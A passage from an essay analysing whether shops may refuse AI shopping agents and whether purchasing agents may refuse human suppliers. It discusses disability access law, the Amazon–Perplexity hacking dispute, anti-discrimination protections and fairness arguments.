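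The law is unclear on whether the shop must admit her agent. American courts disagree about how far the ADA covers online-only businesses, and the American Council of the Blind is campaigning for a federal bill that would plainly require accessible websites and apps. The National Federation of the Blind has sued the federal government for delaying web accessibility rules. Britain's Equality Act requires businesses to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, and since June 2025 the European Accessibility Act has required most online shops in the EU to be accessible. Neither law mentions AI agents, and a shop could probably comply by making its own pages accessible.

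The Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief also warned that Amazon's reading of the hacking law would let websites forbid screen readers. A shop has little reason to forbid them, since a screen reader doesn't buy anything by itself. An agent can buy things by itself, so the shop could fairly require a spending cap and a final confirmation, as long as the customer can confirm without looking at a picture or showing her face. The shop shouldn't demand medical proof of her disability, because that would add another obstacle, like hCaptcha's registration.

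But admitting agents wouldn't excuse an inaccessible site. Some blind customers can't afford an agent or don't want to give one their bank details. Taylor also says that AI tools don't protect a site's owner from an ADA lawsuit.

### Honest developers and operators

Larkspur loses a fee when a shop refuses its agent, and it may lose the customer if enough shops do the same. It objects that it is penalized for other companies' misconduct. But Larkspur is a business that chose to enter this market, and shops don't owe it sales. It can also act to reduce refusals, for example by signing its requests or promising to cover losses.

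The complaint is stronger against a dominant company that uses security as a pretext to keep out a rival. Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity accused Amazon of doing this to promote its own AI tools. That accusation fits competition law better than a theory of discrimination, because it depends on Amazon's market power rather than on whether Amazon dislikes AI.

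Small developers are also more vulnerable to legal threats. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief, Facebook threatened the makers of the Friendly browser with anti-hacking laws in 2020 because the browser changed how Facebook looked to users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that the Perplexity ruling may give AI developers some protection from such claims.

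Bans on automated tools can also hurt people who have never used a shopping agent. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in a brief that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalists and researchers from studying online platforms. One study that exposed racial discrimination on Airbnb used browser automation to send requests to hosts. If a website could forbid all such software, it could also prevent matched-pair tests of its own conduct.

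### People whom AI agents refuse

Anti-discrimination laws protect particular traits. American employment law covers race, sex, religion, national origin, age and disability, among others, and Britain's Equality Act lists nine protected characteristics. Neither includes being human, and no country appears to have made it a protected trait. Legislators had no reason to protect it, because everyone who might apply for a job or rent a flat was human. So a purchasing agent would not break these laws merely by refusing every human supplier.

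The carpenter might have a claim if the rule mostly excluded people of her ethnic origin. But the doctrine from *Griggs* protects employees and job applicants, and she is an independent supplier. Another federal law, Section 1981, forbids racial discrimination in private contracts, but she would have to prove that the discrimination was intentional. That could be difficult when software made the decision. At the Perplexity hearing, a second judge, John Hinderaker, asked in the context of hacking, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" A court could face the same problem here.

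A person who is unjustifiably refused may not find out what went wrong. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose algorithm rejects black mortgage applicants although the bank has hidden their race from it. The algorithm might be using their addresses, but if it is a complicated neural network, it may be impossible to tell.

Job applicants have more protection, at least in law. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) reports that 42% of job seekers had had to take an automated test or interview, and that disabled people reported difficulties more often than others. Some had to turn off their assistive technology. The National Federation of the Blind reports that some AI interview systems score eye contact and facial expressions, which blind candidates may not be able to produce in the usual way. The ADA makes the employer responsible even if another company supplied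 the system, but an applicant who complains may lose any chance of the job.

Some laws protect people from decisions made by machines alone. Hale (2026), in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, reports that California employers can no longer rely solely on AI to discipline or fire a worker. With some exceptions, EU data protection law restricts purely automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and it often lets that person request human review. Only humans have these rights, which is the nearest the law comes to protecting people for being human. But a manager could review the carpenter's case properly and still prefer AI suppliers.

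### Why the same rule wrongs some more than others

Suppose a hundred customers want to use agents at the furniture shop, and three of them are blind. With the times from the earlier example, a ban makes each blind customer lose more than sixteen times as much time as each sighted one. The 97 sighted customers still lose more in total, 776 minutes compared with about 400. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that one should compare the complaints of individuals rather than add them up, and by that comparison each blind customer has the stronger complaint. The shop could also easily meet the blind customers' complaints by making an exception for three people.

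The shop's reason can therefore justify the ban for one customer but not for another. If unauthorised orders by agents were a real problem, it might be fair to ask a sighted customer to spend eight more minutes on an order. The same problem wouldn't justify shutting out someone who has no other workable way to buy, when a spending cap would prevent most of the losses.

A purchasing agent's rule against human suppliers is harder on the people it excludes than the shop's ban on AI agents is on most of its customers. The dental practice can still have a person order the chairs, but if the purchasing agent also rejects offers an AI makes on the carpenter's behalf, she has no way to sell to that buyer.
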